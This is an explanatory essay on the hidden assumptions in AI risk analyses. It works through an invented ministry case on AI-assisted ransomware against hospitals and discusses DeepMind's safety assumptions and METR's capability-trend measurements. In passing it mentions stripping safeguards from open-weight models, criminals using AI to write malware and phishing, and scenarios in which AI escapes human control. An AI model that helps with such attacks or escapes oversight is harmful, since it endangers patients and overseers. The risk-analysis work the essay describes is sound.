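# Assumptions behind analyses of how AI changes risk

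## What an AI risk analysis contains and where assumptions enter it

An AI risk analysis tries to work out how an AI system, or the advance of AI in general, changes the chance of serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. AI companies carry out these analyses before they release a model, and governments do so before they decide what to regulate or protect. Every analysis relies on assumptions, which are statements the analyst takes as true without establishing them. Many assumptions hardly matter, but some are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion changes if one of them is false.

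### Risk as a set of scenarios

The usual definition of risk is 45 years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took a risk analysis to be the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. The answer takes the form of a list. Each row describes a scenario (a course of events that ends in damage) and gives its probability and the size of the damage. The risk is the whole list:

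R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to measuring risk by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results, because this treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent nuisance. Suppose one danger is certain to close one hospital, and another has a 1% chance of closing 100 hospitals. The expected number of closures is one in both cases, but a health minister would regard them as different problems.

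A hazard is a source of danger, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a liner. In AI, the hazard is usually a capability, such as skill at writing malicious software. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A higher score on a test of hacking skill indicates a greater hazard, but the harm still depends on who is exposed and how well they are protected.

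The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 estimate of accident risks in nuclear power plants, worried less about the accidents in the study than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the alternatives to building reactors also have risks nobody has thought of, so the gap cannot settle the choice by itself. They added that the analyst can include a final row for "everything else" and assign it a probability, based partly on the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet. That fact was some evidence about reactors, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems, which change every few months and have had little time to go wrong.

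Kaplan and Garrick treat the probability of an event that has never happened as a measure of someone's knowledge, so it depends on who is estimating it. They recall a man whose mailbox someone had put a rattlesnake in. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two honest analysts can likewise reach different figures for the same danger because they know or assume different things, and a reader who sees only the figures cannot tell why they differ.

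### From a capability to a closed hospital

In an invented case, a health ministry asks in December 2026 whether AI raises the expected number of serious attacks on hospital computer networks over the next 36 months. It must decide whether to pay for stronger defences at once or spread the work over its ordinary budgets. It counts an attack as serious if it keeps a hospital's clinical systems down for more than 24 hours. This threshold and every other figure in the case are illustrative. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted single figures such as the expected number the ministry wants, so a careful analyst would also report how far the true number might differ from it.

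*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches how such an attack might run. Moderately well-resourced criminals use AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. They then attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. If the victim is a hospital instead of a firm, the chain from hazard to harm has five links, and each contains an assumption.

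1. **A model has the capability.** It can find a way into an unpatched server, say, or write an email that fools ward staff. The analyst assumes that test results show what the model can do outside the test. Because the question covers 36 months, the analyst also needs an assumption about how fast the capability will grow.
2. **A threat actor gains access to it.** A threat actor is a person, group or state that might cause the harm on purpose. Here the assumption is about how soon, and to how many such actors, the capability spreads.
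3. **The actor tries an attack.** Criminals have other targets. The analyst assumes a number of groups, a number of attempts for each, and some reason why they would pick hospitals over banks.
4. **The attack gets past the defences.** This takes an assumption about how good hospital security is now, and another about whether it will improve, since defenders can use AI as well.
5. **The attack does damage.** Backups may work or fail, and staff may or may not cope on paper. The analyst assumes how long the systems stay down and what that does to patients.

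The access link depends heavily on the type of model. Developers often keep frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, on company servers, where they can refuse requests or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. An analyst can therefore rely somewhat on safeguards when assuming that criminals will use company-run frontier models, but much less when assuming that they will use open-weight models.

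Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quantify this kind of chain using the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack. Separating actors from attempts is useful because AI might draw in people who would never have tried before or let existing groups work faster, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

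Many company analyses stop early in the chain. Murray and colleagues point out that frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk. Capability is a reasonable place to start, since a model that cannot help with an attack adds nothing to the later links, but a capability result alone does not answer the ministry's question.

### Assumptions about the world, the scope and the calculation

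Most of the assumptions in that chain are about the world. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe named several typical ones: how often threat actors attempt a given attack, how much expertise each step takes, how well countermeasures work, and how far AI capabilities turn into practical help. Evidence could in principle show that any of these is wrong, even if nobody has that evidence today.

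Assumptions about scope are different, because the analyst chooses them. They set which harms count, to whom, over what period and from which attackers. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations, and then choose a small set by asking which are plausible, which have happened before and where AI would help most. Such cuts are necessary, but an analyst who forgets them may treat the total for the chosen scenarios as the total for everything. Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current methods give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a ministry choose between two defences, but it is a poor basis for announcing that hospitals are safe. If the ministry counts only attacks on hospitals' own networks, for example, it leaves out an attack on a laboratory company that serves forty hospitals, which could be the worst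 case.

The third kind of assumption concerns the structure of the calculation, and it is the easiest to overlook because it looks like arithmetic. Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct only if each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Correcting for this is laborious because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have forty-five. Methods such as Bayesian networks can represent these connections, but they require more numbers to be estimated.

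Even the number of steps is an assumption of this kind. Murray and colleagues found advantages in small steps, which are easier for an expert to judge and can show where an attack is most likely to fail. But experts who estimate separate steps may each have a different attack in mind, and the combined steps may then describe an attack that could never happen. Most models also represent a single moment, with fixed attackers and defenders, although both will change over 36 months.

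### Baseline, uplift and conditional estimates

To say that AI raises a risk, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the level of risk without the AI system or change under study. For example, the baseline could be the number of serious hospital attacks a country would see by the end of 2029 with no further change in attackers' AI tools.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the tools it already had. For example, a gang gains uplift if a model cuts the time it needs to write malware that a hospital's security software will miss from a week to a day. But writing malware faster may lead to few or no additional attacks if the gang's main difficulty is collecting ransoms without getting caught.

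Murray and colleagues first estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask what AI changes. To test the review of these baseline figures, they sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that people who know past attacks can spot a bad baseline figure, though the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with unusually rich experience. For scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, there is no AI-free baseline to check.

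The choice of baseline can determine an analysis's conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers may compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If every developer uses the latest competing model as the baseline, each release can appear to add little risk even as the total risk rises. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers come to use AI routinely, it becomes hard to find data on attacks without AI to serve as a baseline.

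The ministry could compare the next 36 months with a world in which attackers use no AI, or with one in which they keep the AI tools they have in December 2026 and get nothing better. It chooses the second because its recent records come from that world and its budget can only affect what happens next. The baseline therefore includes any rise in attacks that AI had already caused by December 2026. This changes the question from whether AI raises the number of attacks to whether further progress and spread of AI will raise it, and the ministry should say so when it publishes the answer.

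A conditional estimate is an estimate of risk that holds only if stated assumptions are true. For example, the ministry might expect more serious attacks than at baseline if criminals can run a model as good as today's best by the end of 2027 and hospitals fix security flaws no faster than they do now. Nearly every estimate of AI risk depends on assumptions in this way, whether or not its author states them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that a failed assumption about a system's behaviour or its safeguards can invalidate a whole safety assessment, and that current approaches often leave such assumptions undocumented.

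### Why AI needs more assumptions than reactors or aircraft

Other industries set numerical limits on catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

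Such limits are useful because engineers can check a design against them. They can break a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, look up or model how often each one fails, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this method does not carry over to AI. A modern AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and further training or a new release can change its behaviour. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. General-purpose models also work in open-ended settings, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail or be used. Where misuse is the worry, there is also an opponent who can look for the weakest target.

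Past data are also thin. Murray and colleagues note that there is little evidence on harm that can be tied directly to AI. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these reports may reflect what attracted attention more than what was likely or severe. Many safeguards are too new to have a record in real use.

The contrast is one of degree, since nuclear analysts also rely on expert judgement for rare events, and their critics also worried about missing scenarios. The hospital case is among the easier AI risks to analyse because ransomware existed before today's models and left records. Even there, Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. The ministry can count attacks, but it will struggle to tell which of them AI made possible.

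### Who has to produce these analyses

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess such risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a voluntary way to meet this duty, and providers may show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026.

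Developers who sign the Code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk, and estimate its probability and severity. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. They have a lot of freedom in choosing their methods. The modelling must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the estimate can be as simple as the word "moderate" or as detailed as a range of percentages paired with a range of euro amounts. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art.

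California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of frontier models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. These developers choose the thresholds and methods themselves.

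The statute nevertheless contains assumptions. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Information from a model does not count if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so the law has a built-in baseline. Cyberattacks count only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on one hospital by a criminal gang steering a model would therefore fall outside the definition, however much the model helped. The EU Code treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, but signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, not to health ministries, so the ministry will have to do its own analysis.

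## Finding the assumptions and writing them down

An analyst at a health ministry could easily write "AI will let many more people attack hospitals" without noticing that the sentence depends on unstated assumptions about what models can do, what criminals want and how hospitals will respond. Listing those assumptions is a separate task from estimating the risk, and it should come first.

Military planners have a method for this. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described how the research institute RAND had helped the US Army plan for the decades after the Cold War, when no single forecast of the future looked likely. They started from an existing plan and asked what it took for granted about the world. A risk analyst can start from a conclusion instead. Adapted in this way, the job has five steps:

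1. State the conclusion, and the decision that depends on it.
2. Ask what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and write down every answer, including the obvious ones.
3. Rewrite each answer as a premise that somebody could find to be false, with a quantity and a date wherever possible.
4. Record the evidence for each premise and how much confidence it justifies.
5. Imagine each premise false in turn. If the conclusion changes, mark the premise as load-bearing.

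### Looking for what nobody wrote down

The second step is the hardest. For the Army, Dewar and colleagues read the documents behind a proposed doctrine, interviewed its developers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these and left eight implicit. Among the examples the RAND team published, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important to the plan. This is a single case, but the result makes sense because people tend to write down the assumptions they have already thought about.

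Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for a plan's assumptions in the choices behind it. If an army plans to stress offensive operations, a reader can ask what would have to be true for that to be right. A promise to produce the best possible soldiers reveals much less, because no army would plan to produce the worst. Similarly, a ministry that pays for backups before email filters is probably assuming that some attackers will get in whatever it does. Another clue is that a plan relies heavily on something but doesn't cover what to do without it.

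Some assumptions go unstated because nobody wants to raise them. In its documents, the Army took for granted that there would still be a separate army in 15 years. A health ministry might prefer not to ask whether hospitals will spend money meant for security on other things.

Other assumptions look like facts. Dewar and colleagues deliberately defined an assumption without reference to whether it is true, so that planners could not protect a claim from scrutiny by calling it a fact. Their example is the claim that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which sounds like a fact but depends on indirect measurement. They worried most about judgements that had "ossified into 'facts'" in an organisation's thinking.

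Outsiders are good at spotting such assumptions. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends showing people the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites readers to add any that seem obvious to them. Dewar recalled telling the head of planning at a manufacturing company in late 2000 that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The man was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

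A list of assumptions can get too long to use, and Dewar and colleagues remark that 2,000 would clearly be too many. They still advise planners to include too much at first, and to involve the organisation's leaders in any cuts. Otherwise, an analyst who drops an assumption without saying so is making a decision for the minister.

### Recording evidence and confidence

An outsider can do much of this work using only a published report. In *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) took a flood-risk study of the Norwegian city of Bergen, marked every passage that contained an assumption, and rewrote each assumption as a plain statement. After removing duplicates, they too had 23. They scored each for how well scientists understand the process, how good the data are, whether experts agree, and how realistic the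 assumption is. Ten were low risk, seven medium and six high. The high-risk group included the assumptions that flood models are accurate enough and that public agencies will carry out adaptation measures properly.

These scores measure how poorly supported an assumption is, not how much the study's results depend on it. Eisinger and colleagues could not test that dependence because they had no access to the models behind the study. Anyone judging an AI risk analysis from outside will often lack the same access, and can reasonably ask the author to mark the assumptions that the conclusions depend on most.

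Dewar uses a dinner invitation to show the difference between a load-bearing assumption and a shaky one. The plan always depends on the guest being free, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is shaky only for a first date, who is much more likely to be busy than a spouse on their birthday. An assumption can also be unimportant even when an organization has spent heavily on it. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but its operations would not have changed if it had fought alone. The assumption was therefore unimportant by Dewar and colleagues' definition.

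Assumption deviation risk is engineers' term for the danger that reality will depart from what an analysis assumes. The risk researcher Terje Aven introduced the term in 2013. *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment* (Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, 2020) explains that the analyst considers how far reality might depart from the assumption, how likely that is, how it would affect the consequences, and how good the knowledge behind these judgements is. It suggests asking experts what could cause a departure and whether a similar one has happened before. *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions* (Berner and Flage, 2016) applies a related method to a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry, and warns that a risk figure can hide poor models and limited data.

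Recording the direction of each assumption's bias is also useful. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues sort assumptions into optimistic ones, which understate the risk, best judgements, and conservative ones, which overstate it. Conservative assumptions are fairly harmless if the only question is whether a risk stays below a limit. They can mislead someone comparing options, though, because the option analysed more cautiously will look more dangerous than it is. The ministry is comparing options, so assuming the worst everywhere would not be prudent.

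### Five premises in one sentence

The sentence about hospitals must be more exact before anyone can identify its assumptions. Suppose the ministry settles on the claim that better and more widely available AI will at least double the number of people attacking hospital networks by December 2029, compared with December 2026. The ministry will pay for stronger defences immediately if it expects serious attacks to rise by at least half. All the figures and confidence levels here are illustrative.

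| Premise | What would show it to be false | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2027, an AI model can guide people with no security training through a complete break-in to a test network built like a hospital's, in at least half of attempts. | Trials in which fewer than half of the novices succeed | Medium |
| 2. By the end of 2028, criminals can use such a model for less than €5,000 a month, and no safeguard stops them. | No open-weight model of that standard, and company-run models that reliably block such use | Medium |
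| 3. Lack of technical skill is all that keeps out at least as many people as now carry out ransomware attacks. | Police interviews and criminal forums that point to other obstacles, such as collecting ransoms or fear of arrest | Low |
| 4. The newcomers attack hospitals as often as existing attackers do. | Incident records that show newcomers choosing other targets | Medium |
| 5. The share of attempts that keep clinical systems down for more than 24 hours stays at no less than three-quarters of its December 2026 level. | Incident records that show a steeper fall | Low |

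The third premise was implicit in the word "let", which implies that something is holding people back and that AI will remove it. If the real obstacle is something else, the number of attackers may hardly change even if the first two premises are true. This premise also has the least evidence, since people who never became criminals leave few records. The fifth premise was implicit in the word "attack", which can mean anything from a failed phishing email to a week without patient records.

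To see how much depends on a premise, the ministry can compare two quantities from Bani-Mustafa and colleagues. One is the departure that experts expect, as a share of the assumed value:

D = (pₜ − p) / p

Here p is the value in the analysis and pₜ is the value the experts believe. The other is the margin, or how far the value can move before the decision changes. If experts think newcomers will attack hospitals only 80% as often as existing attackers, D is −20% for the fourth premise. With twice as many attackers and everything else unchanged, the newcomers' rate could fall to 50% of the existing attackers' rate before the expected rise dropped below half, so the decision stays the same. The fifth premise has a much smaller margin, because the analysis no longer supports paying at once if the share of attempts that succeed falls by more than a quarter.

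Checking premises one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose newcomers attack 80% as often and the success share also falls to 80% of its old level. Each change is within its own margin, but with both, serious attacks rise by 44% (1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44), and the ministry should no longer pay at once. For this reason, Bani-Mustafa and colleagues call for further analysis when several assumptions are moderately doubtful, even if none is alarming by itself.

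### What Google DeepMind assumes

AI developers have begun to publish lists of this kind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). For illustration they picture a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name five core assumptions, and each one shapes the plan:

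- **The current paradigm continues.** Developers will keep making progress through more computation and data, through learning and search, and through better algorithms. This allows DeepMind to design safeguards for systems built roughly like today's.
- **There is no human ceiling.** AI capabilities will not stop at the level of the most capable people. The plan therefore does not rely on human supervisors alone, and uses AI systems to help oversee other AI systems.
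- **Timelines are uncertain.** Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. DeepMind therefore favours safeguards that it can add quickly to its existing training methods over approaches that might offer firmer guarantees but might not be ready.
- **Progress may accelerate.** AI systems that do research could speed up the development of better AI systems. People would then have little time to react to new problems, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work as well.
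- **Progress is approximately continuous.** Capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if computation and research effort grow gradually. This allows DeepMind to test its approach as it goes, and to leave the problems of much more powerful systems until later.

Three of these make the plan more demanding. If AI does stop at the human level, or arrives late, or never accelerates, DeepMind will have prepared for something that did not happen, which is a waste but not a disaster. The other two make the plan easier, and they are where it could break. If a large jump came without warning, problems that DeepMind had put off would arrive before anyone had worked on them. (Whether the evidence supports continuity and acceleration is a separate question.)

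Shah and colleagues say their first assumption could be false in two ways. If the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the danger will also shrink, so the plan fails "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the approach. An entry like this is more useful than a bare statement of confidence because readers can see which kind of failure to worry about.

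The assumption that matters most to a hospital appears in a passage on misuse, so a reader who copied out only the five core assumptions would miss it. Shah and colleagues say openly there that their approach relies on dangerous capabilities arising in frontier models that come from centralised development. DeepMind's defence against misuse consists largely of keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, which works only if somebody can withhold them. Shah and colleagues note that the assumption could fail if, for example, the danger came from several components working together, each of them easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

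### The normal-technology position

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the best-known alternative premises. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and deciding to use them, and argue that each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly races ahead, and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

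Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to reduce uncertainty and to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. This advice is sensible under their premises, though someone who expected a sudden leap would find it reckless.

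They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities. That limits how far a risk analyst can use the essay, because a median doesn't show how large the tail is. A person could accept the essay's whole account of the median and still worry about a 5% chance of something much worse.

Nineteen months later, the two joined Rishi Bommasani to launch a research organisation and restate their views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to measure progress towards it, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The 2025 essay held that keeping AI under control required no drastic policy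 interventions, whereas the 2026 article calls for "dramatic institutional change". The article keeps the essay's central premise that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues use a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously, and they want to score high on both. They argue that many AI executives score high only on the first, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down because they see no other protection. People who want to keep existing institutions as they are score high only on the second.

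By late 2026, both groups are preparing for rapid progress in AI capabilities, and Kapoor and colleagues now disagree with DeepMind more about who will have those capabilities than about how fast they will arrive. Securing models and screening users is a sensible focus if a few companies hold the capabilities, but it cannot be enough if they are widely available. Kapoor and colleagues plan for wide availability, so they treat alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as only one part of a broad set of defences centred on resilience. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since Shah and colleagues also want AI to help patch critical infrastructure quickly. But a ministry that expects a few companies to hold the capabilities might reasonably leave much of the work to developers, while one that expects them to be widely available would start with backups for its own hospitals.

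The premise about slow institutions is less reassuring for hospitals than it sounds, because it also suggests that their defences will improve slowly. Training, budgets and procurement rules may delay the use of AI across the economy, including in hospitals, but criminal gangs don't have to follow procurement rules.

### When an analyst may assume the setting

Each author so far has offered some defence of their premises, but the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales openly declines to. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), he asks whether many separate harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth, could worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. He assumes "without argument" that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents with insatiable goals will not appear. He also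 assumes that AI will quickly become more capable and more widely used.

Bales calls this a conditional threat model, which assesses the risk of catastrophe given that the future unfolds in a specified way. He defends the approach by comparing it with NASA's. When the agency studies how a space mission could fail, it looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that they will happen. Bales likewise claims only that his setting is plausible enough to prepare for.

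This is legitimate as long as the purpose is to find out what could go wrong, the author states the setting, and the setting is not far-fetched. It can even make an argument stronger. Bales asks whether things could still go badly wrong without a dominant actor or an insatiable machine, the most dramatic elements of AI catastrophe stories. Readers who find those elements silly therefore can't dismiss the argument for relying on them.

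Bales concentrates on how things might go badly and sets aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defence more than attack. That is a fair way to explore a danger, but the ministry could not use his model to show that attacks on hospitals will rise overall, because that depends on the possibility he set aside.

### Common faults

Hidden premises are the most common fault, and probability judgements are a good place to look for them. Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, point out that an expert who gives a probability may be relying on beliefs about how a system works that nobody has written down as assumptions. For example, an expert who puts the success rate of phishing emails at 3% may be picturing a hospital with a modern email filter. Once the figure is in a spreadsheet, it looks like data, and readers can't see that it assumes a filter.

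Some premises are stated openly but are too vague to be proved wrong. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five tests of whether AI is developing like earlier technologies or breaking with them. One is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is a good start because it identifies something to observe, but without a measure of "overwhelmed", two people with opposing predictions could watch the same events and both claim to have been right. DeepMind's continuity assumption is similarly vague because it rules out "large" jumps without specifying a size. A premise that something is merely plausible, such as powerful AI by 2030, is almost impossible to refute. It can justify preparing for an event, but an analyst should not use it as a forecast.

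The most damaging fault is to report a conditional result as if it were unconditional. This usually happens in the summary, where the "if" gets cut to save space. Suppose the ministry's analyst finds a 60% chance that serious attacks will rise by half, provided that criminals can run a model as good as today's best by the end of 2027, and gives that condition an even chance. The overall probability is:

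P(rise) = P(rise | condition) × P(condition) + P(rise | no condition) × P(no condition)

With these illustrative figures, the first part is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The second part depends on a case the analyst has not studied, and could add between 0 and 50 percentage points. The overall figure is therefore between 30% and 80%, and a headline of "60%" is unjustified.

Filling in the missing case is worthwhile for one or two premises. Eisinger and colleagues note that it quickly becomes unworkable for the many assumptions in a typical risk assessment, and that each new probability tends to bring new assumptions. For the other premises, the analyst has to keep the condition in the sentence, including in the version the minister reads.

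## Choosing a rate of capability growth

The ministry's first premise was that by the end of 2027, an AI model would be able to guide novices through a complete break-in to a hospital-style test network. To judge that date, the analyst needs to know roughly how far today's models are from this ability and how fast they are improving. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

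### What "pace" can mean

Inputs such as computing power, money and experiments are the easiest to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI warned that its overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

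Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that test what a model can do. Their scores stop at 100%, and a rise from 40% to 50% may be a much smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Whether AI appears to be "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" therefore depends partly on the measure.

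Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got different results from different measures when it checked whether progress had sped up. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, in which models work without external tools. It suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on working without tools, and notes that it had little early data for the fourth measure. Still, two analysts who each picked one of these measures could have given a minister opposite answers about whether progress had sped up.

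A third option is to record what AI agents achieve in real work. This is closest to what most people want to know, but companies hold the data, and it's easy to confuse what people ask for with what they get. For example, OpenAI found that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its coding agent, Codex, asked it for something that would take a person over an hour, but this figure doesn't measure how often Codex succeeded.

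The measure forecasters use most is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025 in Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is popular partly because hours of human work are much easier to picture than points on a benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers. The chart covers software tasks, and METR wrote in its 2025 announcement that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

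### How METR gets from task times to a doubling time

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's method in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a small AI model. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied has 228 tasks.
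2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable measurements, so METR used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times without help, and the scoring program records every success and failure.
4. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time.
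5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by a quarter of a doubling per month, the doubling time is four months.

The curve in the fourth step has the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's horizon figures for it, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.56.

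The first five steps don't use the release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method therefore doesn't force the growth to be exponential, and the straight line is a real finding.

The curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a relationship that could bend. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in advance why longer tasks should stay on the line, and the tasks they studied take people 30 hours at most. An analyst who extrapolates to tasks of 160 hours is assuming that the line stays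 straight.

### The measurements of 2026

METR revised its estimates in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

The revision left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, released in 2023, dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. The models themselves had not changed, and METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

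The starting year matters even more. The last column below shows how much the horizon would grow over the ministry's 36 months if each rate continued.

| Models released | Doubling time | METR's 95% range | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days (old suite) | about 50-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | about 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none given | about 5,000-fold |

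These rates come from largely the same data, but the results differ by a factor of 100. The range of rates for models since 2023 alone implies growth of about 110-fold to 1,200-fold over the period. An analyst who cites "METR's trend" without the starting year omits the most important number.

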